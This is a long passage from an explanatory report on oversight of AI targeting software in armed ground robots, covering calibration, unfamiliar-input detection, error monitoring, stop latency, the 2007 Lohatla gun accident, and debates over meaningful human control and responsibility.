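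Thorough testing can be compatible with fielding a weapon quickly. Testers who join at the start can prevent a late redesign. A December 2025 GAO review found that Pentagon policies for most weapons spending largely failed to reflect practices such as involving testers early, according to Senator Warren's office. An army can also field a robot early with narrow limits, such as having a person aim by hand, and widen them as evidence accumulates.

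In such a robot, the targeting software could record which people it would have flagged, without showing the operator anything or moving the gun. If 20 robots each met 30 people a day, they would have more than 2,995 encounters in five days, in the places where the army fights. The method would not test how operators respond to the software's advice, and an enemy would have little reason to deceive software that never affects a shot. The encounters would also not be fully independent, because the robots would see many of the same people again.

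The bigger difficulty is finding out who those people were. Organisers of a test know which actor is playing the farmer, but at the front somebody would have to work this out afterwards, perhaps from drone footage or by talking to the villagers. Many of the people seen at the edge of a field will never be identified.

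## Detecting competence failures during operation

In service, an army has no correct answers to check the software's decisions against, so it has to infer a drop in competence from indirect signs, such as the software's confidence scores, disagreements between cameras, and what investigators learn about the people the robot shot. Many of these signs are least reliable in unfamiliar places, where the software is also most likely to be wrong.

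### A wrong answer with nothing broken

A camera failure is easy to notice because the screen goes black, but classification software returns a label and a score even for a scene it cannot handle, just as it does when it is right. In a common design, the last step of the program turns raw scores into percentages that add up to 100 across the developers' list of classes. If the list contains only "armed person", "unarmed person" and "vehicle", a grazing cow gets a percentage for each, and the class with the highest percentage becomes its label. Some detectors score each class separately, so the cow could score low on all of them, but this is not guaranteed.

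The robot might classify a farmer holding a hoe as an "armed person" with 92 percent confidence while its self-checks correctly show that the camera, processor and gun mount are working.

### Confidence and its calibration

The score beside the box is the obvious warning sign, since an operator could distrust low ones. This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that labels with 90 percent confidence are right about 90 percent of the time. To measure *calibration error*, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share that were right, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

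calibration error = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose the software labels 100 figures on familiar ground. It labels 60 of them with an average confidence of 95 percent and gets 90 percent of those right. It labels the other 40 with an average confidence of 70 percent and gets 65 percent right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05. In a new valley, the confidence scores stay the same and the operator's screen looks no different, but accuracy falls to 65 percent for the first group and 40 percent for the second. The calibration error rises to 0.30.

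Calibration can fail even when the images stay clear. In the earlier example, 89 percent of alerts were right on a trench line but only 6 percent were right in a village, purely because the village held fewer targets. Software that showed "89 percent" beside its boxes would be well calibrated on the trench line but far too confident in the village.

The most detailed recent measurements come from satellite and aerial images. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image models on clear pictures and on the same pictures with simulated cloud, sensor noise or blur. Average accuracy was 84 percent on clear pictures, 34 percent under medium cloud and 15 percent under the heaviest cloud, which covered the whole image. A well-calibrated model would have lowered its confidence to match its accuracy, but under the heaviest cloud calibration error rose from about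 0.04 to between 0.32 and 0.82, depending on the model, and the models were nearly always overconfident. Blur did much less damage. The models' ranking by calibration on clear pictures was almost unrelated to their ranking under medium cloud, so a buyer could not have used the clear pictures to choose the model with the most reliable confidence scores under cloud.

Calibration can also worsen on new data in tasks unrelated to satellites. In one test in *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), models trained on two collections of digits had about ten times the calibration error on a third. A robot's task is closer to that of software that finds objects as well as naming them. For such software, *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) warns that confidence in a new setting can be too high or too low, and that the error can vary with an object's class and size. A confidence correction that works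 for nearby trucks may therefore be wrong for distant people.

The usual correction, *temperature scaling*, divides a model's raw scores by a number that developers choose so that confidence matches accuracy on familiar data. With this correction, Lehmann and colleagues' satellite-trained models still had an average calibration error of 0.40 under medium cloud. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that such corrections can make calibration worse under severe changes.

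Other methods do better. A training method in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) had lower calibration error than most rival methods at every level of image corruption, and *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research in which larger models tended to be better calibrated on unfamiliar data. One of Lehmann and colleagues' alternatives roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. These studies show that confidence can fail without warning, but none tested targeting software, so they can't be used to predict how badly it would fail on a particular robot.

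Good calibration would still not be enough. Calibration is an average, as Lehmann and colleagues point out, and a program can be well calibrated even if it gives every answer the same score. In the example where 39 percent of alerts were right, software that marked every alert "39 percent" would be perfectly calibrated. The scores would warn the operator that most alerts were wrong, but they would not help the operator find the farmer among them.

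### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

Developers can add a separate check for whether an image resembles the training data. Some checks use the classifier's scores and treat low confidence as a sign of an unfamiliar input. Others measure how far the image's *features*, the numbers that the network computes just before it picks a label, are from those of the training images.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither calculation measures unfamiliarity. A low-confidence score may only mean that a familiar object is hard to classify, such as a soldier half hidden by a wall. An unfamiliar object can also get a high-confidence score if it has the features the network uses to separate its classes. A network that separates armed from unarmed people by a straight line at the shoulder need not learn what distinguishes a hoe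 from a rifle, so the farmer's features may be close to those of real riflemen. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a feature-based detector did barely better than chance at picking out pictures of dogs when the network had learned only aeroplanes, cats and trucks.

Their broader test used 14 image models, with score-based detectors set to accept 95 percent of familiar pictures. On average, the detectors also accepted more than 60 percent of the unfamiliar pictures as familiar. If those rates held for a robot that saw 1,000 objects, 20 of them unfamiliar, its detector would raise about 49 false warnings and fewer than eight correct ones, and an operator would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

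A detector may also miss oddities in parts of an image that the classifier has learned to ignore. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 methods on medical and industrial images. Most did worse when the unfamiliar feature looked unlike the features the classifier relies on. For instance, with a network that examined reddish skin lesions, one method detected stray red ink much better than stray black ink. If targeting software behaves similarly, it might detect an odd-looking rifle but miss a child on a farmer's back.

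Training a network on examples of "other" objects helps only when those examples resemble the unfamiliar objects it later encounters. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other" but did poorly on hamsters and mice. Adding hoes and spades to the training set as "other" may therefore help a network classify rakes correctly, but perhaps not crutches or fishing rods. Larger models trained on more data detect unfamiliar images better, but even the largest that Li and colleagues examined could not detect them all.

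### Disagreement and self-assessment

When two programs label the same person differently, at least one is wrong, so disagreement is a useful alarm. As with a human check, its value depends on how often both make the same mistake. Suppose one program labels ten unarmed farmers as armed. A second program with independent errors and a 10 percent error rate would repeat about one of those mistakes, and disagreement would reveal the other nine. If the second program was trained on the same images and repeated eight of the mistakes, disagreement would reveal only two.

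Developers often compare an *ensemble*, which is several copies of one model trained from different random starting settings. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites a large 2019 study in which ensembles stayed calibrated as conditions changed. Lehmann and colleagues found that ensembles helped only partly. With one of their models, an ensemble reduced calibration error under medium cloud but increased it under the heaviest cloud. Li and colleagues add that more training data makes the copies more alike, so they are less likely to disagree about inputs absent from their training data.

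Different sensors can be more independent than copies of a model. A daylight camera may show the wooden handle and flat blade of a hoe that appears only as a pale line in the thermal image. But at night the camera shows nothing, and a rule that treated every mismatch between the two images as an alarm would stop the robot altogether.

A more ambitious idea is for the machine to report how well it performs in the conditions around it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched a programme called Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) for this purpose. DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) gives the example of a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One distinguishes people from objects in such weather with 90 percent accuracy over more than 1,000 attempts, and the other with 99 percent accuracy over fewer than 100.

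The passenger should probably take the car with the shorter record. If it made one mistake in 99 attempts, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 4.7 percent, which is still less than half the other car's 10 percent. This kind of report is more useful than a bare score because it also gives the amount of evidence. DARPA's *CAML* lists the programme as complete and describes its aims, but gives no measured results.

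A robot that reported its record in this way would still have to sort the present scene into the right category. It could easily recognise "dusk, light rain, 400 metres", but the relevant fact may be that villagers here clear their ditches in the evening, and nobody has kept a record for that category. The record also has to come from encounters in which somebody established whether the robot was right.

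### When nobody learns who was hit

In July 2016, American special operations forces bombed buildings near Tokhar, in northern Syria, and reported killing 85 fighters. Azmat Khan's 2021 investigation for The New York Times, reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*, found that the bombs had hit houses where families were sheltering and had killed more than 120 villagers. Anyone who judged the targeting by the first report would have counted it as a success.

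Khan obtained 1,311 of the military's own assessments of alleged civilian deaths from air strikes. Officials had interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases. They regularly dismissed allegations because video showed no bodies in the rubble, though the footage was often too short to be conclusive. In many cases, the command that had approved a strike also examined it. The military recorded children among the casualties in 27 percent of strikes. At the sites reporters visited, the figure was 62 percent, according to the Reporters Committee, a press-freedom group whose litigation helped obtain the files. Part of that gap may come from which sites the reporters could reach.

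The same error can affect both the shot and the review. Duck of Minerva (2014), a blog on world politics, summarises an analysis of why American casualty counts were lower than those of outside groups. The analysis attributes the difference to misidentification, because irregular fighters are hard to tell from civilians, and to assessing damage from the air rather than on the ground. If an operator mistook a farmer for a soldier because the picture was blurred, a second look at the same picture will probably confirm the mistake.

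A machine gun destroys less evidence than a bomb. The farmer's body and the hoe would still be lying in the field, and a patrol that reached them could correct the record. But armies send robots to places too dangerous for patrols, and the front may move before anyone gets there.

Investigation also needs staff. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that a Pentagon data platform on civilian harm had been on track for first use in October 2025, but that the department's components ended its funding and lost or reassigned many of the people who worked on the problem. In May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander overseeing the war in Iran, said that US forces had no means of corroborating reported strikes on hospitals and schools, according to The Intercept (2026). An unnamed official told the outlet that the civilian-harm team at US Central Command had shrunk from ten people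 to one (*Total Whitewash*, 2026). Cooper told senators that there was one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions. That ratio measures how much the military was investigating, so it can't serve as an error rate.

Targets that the software fails to flag leave even less evidence. If an unflagged soldier walks on without shooting, no one investigates.

### How long a decline can go unnoticed

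Suppose a robot and its operator choose the right target in 90 percent of engagements during testing. The army then moves the robot to new terrain, where they are right only 70 percent of the time. Investigators can establish the truth in ten engagements. If the errors are independent, the chance of finding at most one is

0.7¹⁰ + 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.028 + 0.121 ≈ 0.15.

A system whose error rate has tripled still has about a 15 percent chance of scoring nine or ten out of ten, which would look the same as its test result.

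An army could decide in advance how many errors should raise an alarm. A strict rule also stops robots that are performing normally:

| Alarm rule | Chance of catching the fall to 70% | Chance of a false alarm at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more errors in 10 verified engagements | 85% | 26% |
| 3 or more errors in 10 | 62% | 7% |
| 9 or more errors in 50 | 98% | 6% |

Fifty verified engagements are enough for a good answer but may take too long to collect. If investigators can verify one engagement in five, they need 250 to get 50, and by then the robot and its operator will have chosen about 75 wrong targets. Even ten verified engagements require 50 in total, with the wrong target chosen in about 15.

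Errors are even harder to detect if reviewers record some of the dead incorrectly. If they list half of the wrongly chosen people as combatants, the apparent error rate falls from 30 to 15 percent, and the chance of finding at most one error in ten cases rises from 15 to 54 percent. Reviewing more cases in the same way would not remove this bias.

Armies can look for a decline in the software's recognition without waiting for deaths. They could disconnect the gun each morning and have their own soldiers walk past the camera with rifles, spades and stretchers, so that they know what the software should recognize. Thirty passes would reveal a large drop in recognition within an hour, provided that the soldiers varied their clothes, tools and distance. Armies could also watch for sudden changes in the number of alerts or the share that operators reject. They should investigate a jump from one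 rejection in 20 to one in five, but a steady rate is weak evidence that the software is working well if operators have begun to accept whatever it marks.

### Holding fire when the software is unsure

A robot can have a rule that it will not offer a target, or will not fire, when its score falls below a cut-off. Engineers call this *abstention*. The withheld alert may go to the operator for a longer look, or the robot may simply keep the figure in view. With invented figures for 100 alerts in each place, the rule might work like this:

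| | Familiar ground | New terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong alerts, of 100 | 12 | 40 |
| Alerts held back for a low score | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong alerts among those held back | 8 | 4 |
| Real targets among those held back | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong alerts that still get through | 4 | 36 |

On familiar ground, the rule removes two-thirds of the wrong alerts, but it also causes the robot to delay or miss 12 real targets. In the new terrain, the software gives wrong alerts high confidence, so holding back its ten least confident alerts is no better than holding back ten at random. Lehmann and colleagues found the same pattern in satellite images. Setting aside the least confident tenth of the answers improved accuracy on clear images, but the benefit shrank to nothing as conditions worsened, and for a few models accuracy fell slightly.

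The delays can also harm soldiers, because the 12 real targets may include a machine-gunner firing at the infantry behind the robot. If the robot refers all 20 withheld alerts to its operator and each takes 40 seconds, the operator spends more than 13 minutes on them and may leave other robots unwatched during that time. A commander whose operators are overwhelmed will be tempted to lower the cut-off, perhaps during the attack in which mistakes are most likely.

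Rules based on facts outside the classifier are more dependable. The robot could withhold recommendations whenever a figure is fewer than 40 pixels tall, fog cuts visibility below the tested range, or the robot leaves the area its tests covered. The pixel rule would have excluded the farmer, who was 15 pixels tall, however high the classifier's confidence score. It would also exclude every soldier at that distance until somebody zoomed in or sent a drone. These rules don't require an estimate of whether the software is right in a particular case, so they are easier for a commander to understand and for an inspector to check.

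### Stopping a gun that fires ten rounds a second

An operator who notices a mistake after the gun has started firing has very little time. The number of rounds that leave the barrel before it stops is

rounds = firing rate × (video delay + time to notice + time to act + command delay).

DefenceTalk's *Remote lethality* (2014) reports that Robert Testa's team of US Army engineers was working with a rate of fire of ten rounds a second. At that rate, a gun fires 20 rounds before the supervisor can stop it, assuming a quarter-second delay each way, one second to notice and half a second to press the button. The first round travels 400 metres in roughly half a second. A stop button can therefore end a long burst or protect someone standing next to the farmer, but it will seldom save the farmer.

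Removing the link delay would still leave 15 rounds fired before the burst stopped, because most of the time goes on human perception and movement. A limit built into the mount, such as five rounds per approval, would end the burst after half a second without anyone having to notice a problem, but it would also hamper a robot that has to hold off an assault.

Testa's principle that a weapon should stop when its link fails does not address competence failures that occur while the link is working perfectly and the weapon is doing what the operator told it to do.

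### The Oerlikon accident

On 12 October 2007, a 35 mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 during training at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. The gun had a crew, and no software had chosen the soldiers as targets. This was a malfunction rather than a competence failure, because the fire was uncommanded, meaning that nobody ordered the gun to shoot in that direction. The incident shows how little time people have to react, even when standing beside the weapon.

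Defence Minister Mosiuoa Lekota described the accident to parliament in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007). Eight guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, set to manual, which meant that crews aimed the barrels and then clamped them. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung all the way to the left and one barrel fired along the line. Lekota put the burst at 15 to 20 shots "in under a second".

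Other accounts of the burst differ. *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (Mail & Guardian, 2007) reported that it lasted one-eighth of a second. That is surely a mistake, because a single barrel would have had to fire at least 120 rounds a second. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) gave eight shells in two seconds. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), published the day after the accident, reported that the gun had sprayed hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty, while an officer tried to stop it. The official version describes a much shorter burst. If the burst lasted two seconds or less, nobody had time to see the barrel turn, understand the danger and intervene.

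The cause is also in dispute. ITWeb reported early on that the military was looking into a software fault. In January 2008 a military board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure where a selector lever met the gearbox that turns the gun, and both the board and the police ruled out software and human negligence. Richard Young, a defence technology expert interviewed by Engelbrecht, was sure there had been negligence. He said the evidence suggested that nobody had fitted the end-stops, which keep the gun from turning outside a set arc and cut its power if it tries. Both explanations could be right, since a broken part may have started the swing and missing end-stops may have let it continue.

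### Logs, incident reports and withdrawal

The board also found that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country and the manufacturer had not told South Africa (Semono, 2008, *Lekota*). When inspectors checked the army's 48 guns, ten had sheared pins. A report of the foreign failure might have prompted that inspection before anyone died.

Armies that use the same targeting software have an even stronger reason to share failure reports than armies that use the same gun. A firing pin wears at a different rate in each gun, but every robot running the same version of the software has the same weakness. If one unit discovers that the software mistakes hoes for rifles, it can warn every other unit using that version.

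The quality of a report depends on the log behind it. A log with only the label, the score and the button press would show that a human approved the shot, and could make the operator look solely responsible. To work out what went wrong, investigators need the original video from before and after the shot, the software version, exactly what the operator's screen showed, and the time of each step. They also need the alerts that operators rejected and a sample of the people the software never flagged. The rejected alerts are especially useful because they record mistakes that harmed nobody, which will be far more common than deaths.

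Someone then has to look for patterns across cases. Lewis (2014), in *Improving Lethal Action*, proposes reconstructing individual strikes, tallying the factors that contributed to bad outcomes, and changing guidance accordingly. Lewis reports that this approach reduced civilian casualties and made missions more successful in Afghanistan, though only after years in which the lessons had not taken hold. He recommends an independent team with full access to operational data. Such analysis was missing from the files that Khan obtained, which rarely documented any attempt to identify root causes and which the military had not analysed together.

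South Africa's response to the Oerlikon accident is a fair model for withdrawing a weapon. The army stopped firing all its 35 mm anti-aircraft guns until it knew the cause, according to parliamentary answers published by the People's Assembly. A soldiers' union demanded that independent experts certify similar weapons before they returned to service (Sowetan, 2007). The board recommended inspection, a safer design and new operational tests before the army accepted the guns again.

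Withdrawing software is harder in one respect, because no inspection can separate sound copies from faulty ones. But an army can keep using the robots while it restricts the software. It can switch off the function that nominates targets and let operators aim by hand, or allow the software along empty trench lines but not in villages. Because such a pause is less disruptive than losing use of the robot, a commander can order one on weaker evidence, such as two errors in ten verified engagements, and accept a roughly one-in-four chance of pausing a system that is still performing as well as it did in testing.

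The conditions for suspending a robot's automatic target nominations must be set before it goes into service. UN negotiators have discussed requirements for deactivating these weapons, but the ability to switch a robot off is of little use to a commander without agreed grounds for doing so. A single confirmed shot at a protected person, an untested software update or a move outside the tested area could each trigger a suspension. People outside the unit should decide when to restore nominations, because the unit depends on the robot and has an incentive to see its last mistake as a one-off.

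## What would make human control meaningful

An operator can approve every shot and still have little influence over whom the robot kills. Campaigners, soldiers and philosophers call the influence this operator lacks *meaningful human control*, but they disagree about what it requires. Liu and Xu (2025) found in *Human-controllable AI* that the term still had no universally accepted definition.

### Where the phrase came from

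The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British organisation Article 36. The paper compared two British statements that are hard to reconcile. In March 2013, a defence minister promised Parliament that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and as "entirely legal" if the system properly applied the law.

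Article 36 pointed out that somebody always sets some limits for a weapon, so promising "human control" rules out almost nothing. It asked instead for meaningful control over each attack, with three requirements. The operator and planners must have adequate information about the area, the mission, the weapon's effects and why a person or system suggested the target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) added that control must be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

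Christof Heyns, a UN human rights expert, soon used similar words, telling the Human Rights Council that people should "retain meaningful control over weapons of war", according to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. As the phrase spread, people often dropped the words "over individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that the shorter phrase could mean control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack. For example, a commander who can switch a robot off has some control over the weapon but may have none over whether it shoots a particular farmer.

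### Eight seconds to approve a shot

A robot is watching a tree line at dusk when a figure comes out and hurries towards a stone barn. The software labels the figure "armed person", the gun follows it, and a box appears on the operator's screen. The figure will be behind the barn in eight seconds, and the robot will fire only if the operator approves.

Noticing the box, pressing the button and sending the command take almost two of those seconds, which leaves about six for judgement. If the picture is clear, that is just enough time to tell a hoe from a rifle, which took five seconds in the earlier example. It is too little time to search the hedge for children or to ask a patrol whether anyone still lives nearby.

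Suppose two operators face this alert, and both press the same button within the same eight seconds. The *busy operator* supervises four robots and turned to this screen only when the alert sounded. Nobody has tested the software at dusk or trained this operator on its false alarms. The *prepared operator* has watched this field for an hour, has a second view from a drone, and has practised at dusk with software whose error rate in that light is known.

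#### Informed people and tested weapons

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, began with weapons that armies already use without controversy and asked what control their users have. They arrived at three conditions:

1. People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that what they do is lawful.
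3. Developers have designed and tested the weapon, and the army has trained its users, so that they can control it effectively.

A person who sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on does not have meaningful control, because they aren't deciding anything. Control can still be meaningful when there is little time to decide. A fighter pilot may have seconds to decide whether to fire a missile at an aircraft that only sensors can detect, and a soldier entering a room may have a fraction of a second.

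For the same reason, Horowitz and Scharre reject a stricter standard that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of campaigning experts, proposed in 2014. That standard required "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to abort the attack quickly. People who fired catapults never had such awareness, and they could not stop a rock after launching it.

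The busy operator fails all three conditions and is close to being the person with the light bulb. The prepared operator probably meets them. An inspector could check most of this from training records, test results and a recording of the screen. Deciding what counts as "enough" is harder, because the conditions do not specify how sure an operator must be that the figure is a soldier.

It is hard to show that an accepted practice lacks human control using a standard drawn from accepted weapons. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that can fire at incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft without a person approving each target. Horowitz and Scharre count these systems as controlled because people set the rules, switch the systems on and can switch them off. Their think tank, CNAS (2015), took no position on whether states should adopt the concept of meaningful human control.

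#### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), starts from theories about when people are responsible for their own actions. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see a person in the street who needs help, know that they ought to go out, and still stay indoors. Their own mind causes the behaviour, but good reasons to act differently have no effect on it. The paper extends this idea to people and machines that act together, and sets two conditions for meaningful human control.

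The first condition, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts those reasons depend on. The test is what the system would have done if those facts had been different. For example, would the robot and its operator have held fire if the person had been carrying a hoe instead of a rifle?

Meaningful human control requires more than a robot correctly identifying a target in one case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, a robot that labels everyone beside trees as armed could be right about a particular soldier by accident.

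The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand both what it can do and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects. The same person has to meet both parts. Suppose the programmers know the software confuses tools with rifles at dusk, but assume the commander will allow for this. The commander accepts responsibility, but believes the software is reliable. Nobody then has meaningful control, even though everyone is acting in good faith.

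Testers could check tracking by repeating the eight-second alert with one detail changed, such as a hoe in place of the rifle. The operator would probably be too busy to add much, so the shot would depend on whether the software detected the change. To check tracing, an inspector would also have to question whoever decided that one person could supervise four robots. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that users should find out beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make this possible. An operator supervising four robots may already know that eight seconds will be too short, but a soldier who cannot refuse the shift is much less responsible than the officer who ordered it.

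The philosophers leave open how reliably a system must track. They also distinguish control from good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate robot for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it and is guilty because of that control.

#### Control across the targeting process

Merel Ekelhof, who interviewed military practitioners about targeting, doubts that the operator is the right person to examine. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Ekelhof gives the example of an F-16 pilot who bombs a military compound on a night of cloud and heavy rain. The pilot reads a file on the target, flies within range and releases a satellite-guided bomb when the computer suggests it. The pilot never sees the compound, gathers no intelligence about it and does no legal analysis.

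Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander had already approved the compound as a target before take-off, and someone had estimated the likely harm to civilians. Ekelhof concludes that control is spread over many people and several stages, and that the useful question is whether the military organisation as a whole controls its critical decisions.

This is a better defence of the pilot than of the busy operator. Staff had studied the compound, but nobody had considered the figure until it left the trees. An operator can use maps, orders and test results to decide how to treat armed people in that field in general, but the eight seconds are the only time anyone has to judge this particular person. If a drone crew had followed the figure from an enemy trench and reported a rifle, the operator's approval would be much more like the pilot's.

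#### Where the accounts agree and differ

| Account | What an inspector would ask | Busy operator | Prepared operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre | Did the operator know enough to judge the shot lawful, and did tests and training cover dusk? | No | Probably |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Would a hoe have stopped the shot, and who understood the system and accepted responsibility? | Only if the software noticed it; perhaps nobody | Probably; the operator or commander |
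| Ekelhof | Who judged this person, and when? | Nobody | The operator, with help from the drone |

All of the accounts give weight to work that people do before the alert, and none treats the button press as proof of control or sets a minimum decision time. Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) also gives weight to this earlier work. It reviewed proposals from 2013 to 2021 and found five core elements: awareness, weaponeering (choosing a weapon to suit the target), control of the context, prediction and accountability.

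Accounts of meaningful human control differ over whether a human must judge each target separately. Suppose a commander makes sure that all civilians have left a field, then sets a robot to fire without approval for two hours. This fails Article 36's standard if the robot makes several attacks that each need fresh consideration. Horowitz and Scharre's conditions could allow it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would allow it in principle, but they think current robots cannot track the relevant reasons in unpredictable surroundings. Ekelhof's approach would focus on how the commander knew that the field was clear of civilians.

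### Who answers for the farmer's death

If a busy operator approves firing at a figure who turns out to be a farmer, it may be unclear who is responsible. Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that it is unfair to hold the makers and users of a learning machine responsible for what it does if they can no longer predict its behavior. Society must then either stop using such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm.

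Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) considers three candidates for blame when an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. The designers built a machine that was meant to choose its own targets. The commander sent it into battle but did not choose the victim. The machine chose the victim, but punishing it would be pointless. Because someone must be accountable for such a killing, Sparrow concludes that armies should not use weapons that leave nobody accountable.

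One critic, Schulzke, replies in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the chain of command already divides responsibility among people at different levels. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a sufficiently senior person could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance, which would give a general a strong reason for caution. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people responsible who lack the relevant control can be unfair, and hard to enforce in court.

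The law also separates state responsibility from individual liability, which the philosophical argument tends to join. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for what members of its armed forces do and may owe compensation for violations, even if no court convicts anyone. Commanders can be liable if they knew, or had information from which they should have concluded, that subordinates were going to commit violations, and failed to take feasible steps to prevent them. The drafters had human subordinates in mind. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses work by the legal scholar Neha Jain on which existing doctrines might apply to a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon.

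These rules make it likely that somebody will have to pay or explain, but they do not always identify a guilty person. The same is true with ordinary weapons, for example when a shell that looks sound has a faulty fuse.

The gap narrows when an army has measured how often its robots err. In the earlier example, a careful operator with a clear picture still approved about six false alerts for every 1,000 objects the robot saw. The commander could not predict which people would die, but could estimate how many such mistakes to expect and decide whether to accept them. A commander who sends an untested robot chooses to act without that estimate.

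#### When the operator takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the human nearest to an accident can take the blame despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology and its makers. She calls it a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. She argues that in both, attention to the operators' errors obscured the part played by the systems around them.

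The busy operator is in this position, because the log lists the operator's name and button press beside the farmer's death. If an army called each of the six expected mistakes "operator error" and replaced the operator every time, each replacement would have the same picture and the same eight seconds to decide. Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* makes a related point with an imagined strike that kills six noncombatants. Public discussion focuses on the operator's control and neglects the developers and the planner who authorised the weapon for that area.

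A rule that a human must approve every shot can close the responsibility gap by blaming the wrong person. Whether an operator deserves blame depends on whether they had enough time and information and were free to refuse. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, doubts that operators ever have much freedom. In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, he calls the human in the loop "a nonsensical argument" because operators are nearly always under pressure to defer to the machine. In Hoskins's view, everyone is happy when an operator agrees with the AI and is right, but correctly disagreeing with it changes nothing.

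That goes too far. The Australian trainees at the simulated checkpoint showed no significant tendency to follow the software's labels, and a correct refusal would save the farmer's life. But Hoskins has identified a real imbalance. The operator's mistake is obvious if a refused target turns out to be a soldier who then kills someone, but probably nobody will know the operator was right if the target was a farmer who walks home. So commanders who want operators to be willing to refuse have to protect those who sometimes refuse wrongly.

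### Could machines obey the law better than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that robots might eventually follow IHL better than people do. A soldier who waits to be certain may die, so a frightened soldier is more likely to shoot early. A robot can wait, even until the enemy fires first, because the army risks only a machine. It also has no urge to avenge dead friends, and it doesn't panic as people may under stress. The crew of the *Vincennes*, for example, mistook a climbing airliner for a descending fighter and shot it down, although the ship's computer had correctly recorded the climb.

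Arkin's claim requires only that the robot be better than the soldiers it replaces. Suppose frightened soldiers would wrongly shoot three of every 1,000 civilians they met, and a robot would shoot one. Insisting on soldiers would then lead to two more civilian deaths for every 1,000 encounters. Anyone who defends human control has to explain why the principle justifies those deaths.

But much of the advantage comes from distance rather than autonomy. A remotely controlled robot can also wait, and its operator is in no danger from the figure at the barn. It is fairer to compare an autonomous robot with a calm operator who has a clear picture and some time. Arkin's case is strongest when the operator has neither, since a tired person may interpret a blurred image less accurately than the software would.

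A robot's obedience can also be dangerous, because it has no conscience that could lead it to refuse an unlawful order, as soldiers sometimes do. Arkin proposed software that would block unlawful shots. But the software could only block a shot at the farmer if it recognised the figure as a farmer, which the first program failed to do.

### Control through command

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose moving the human role away from the moment of firing. Their model is *mission command*, in which a commander sets the aim, the limits and the acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to work out how to achieve the aim. They argue that constant supervision removes much of the benefit of autonomy and gives the enemy a communications link to attack. They also argue that there is no accountability gap, because every deployment of a weapon results from a chain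 of human decisions.

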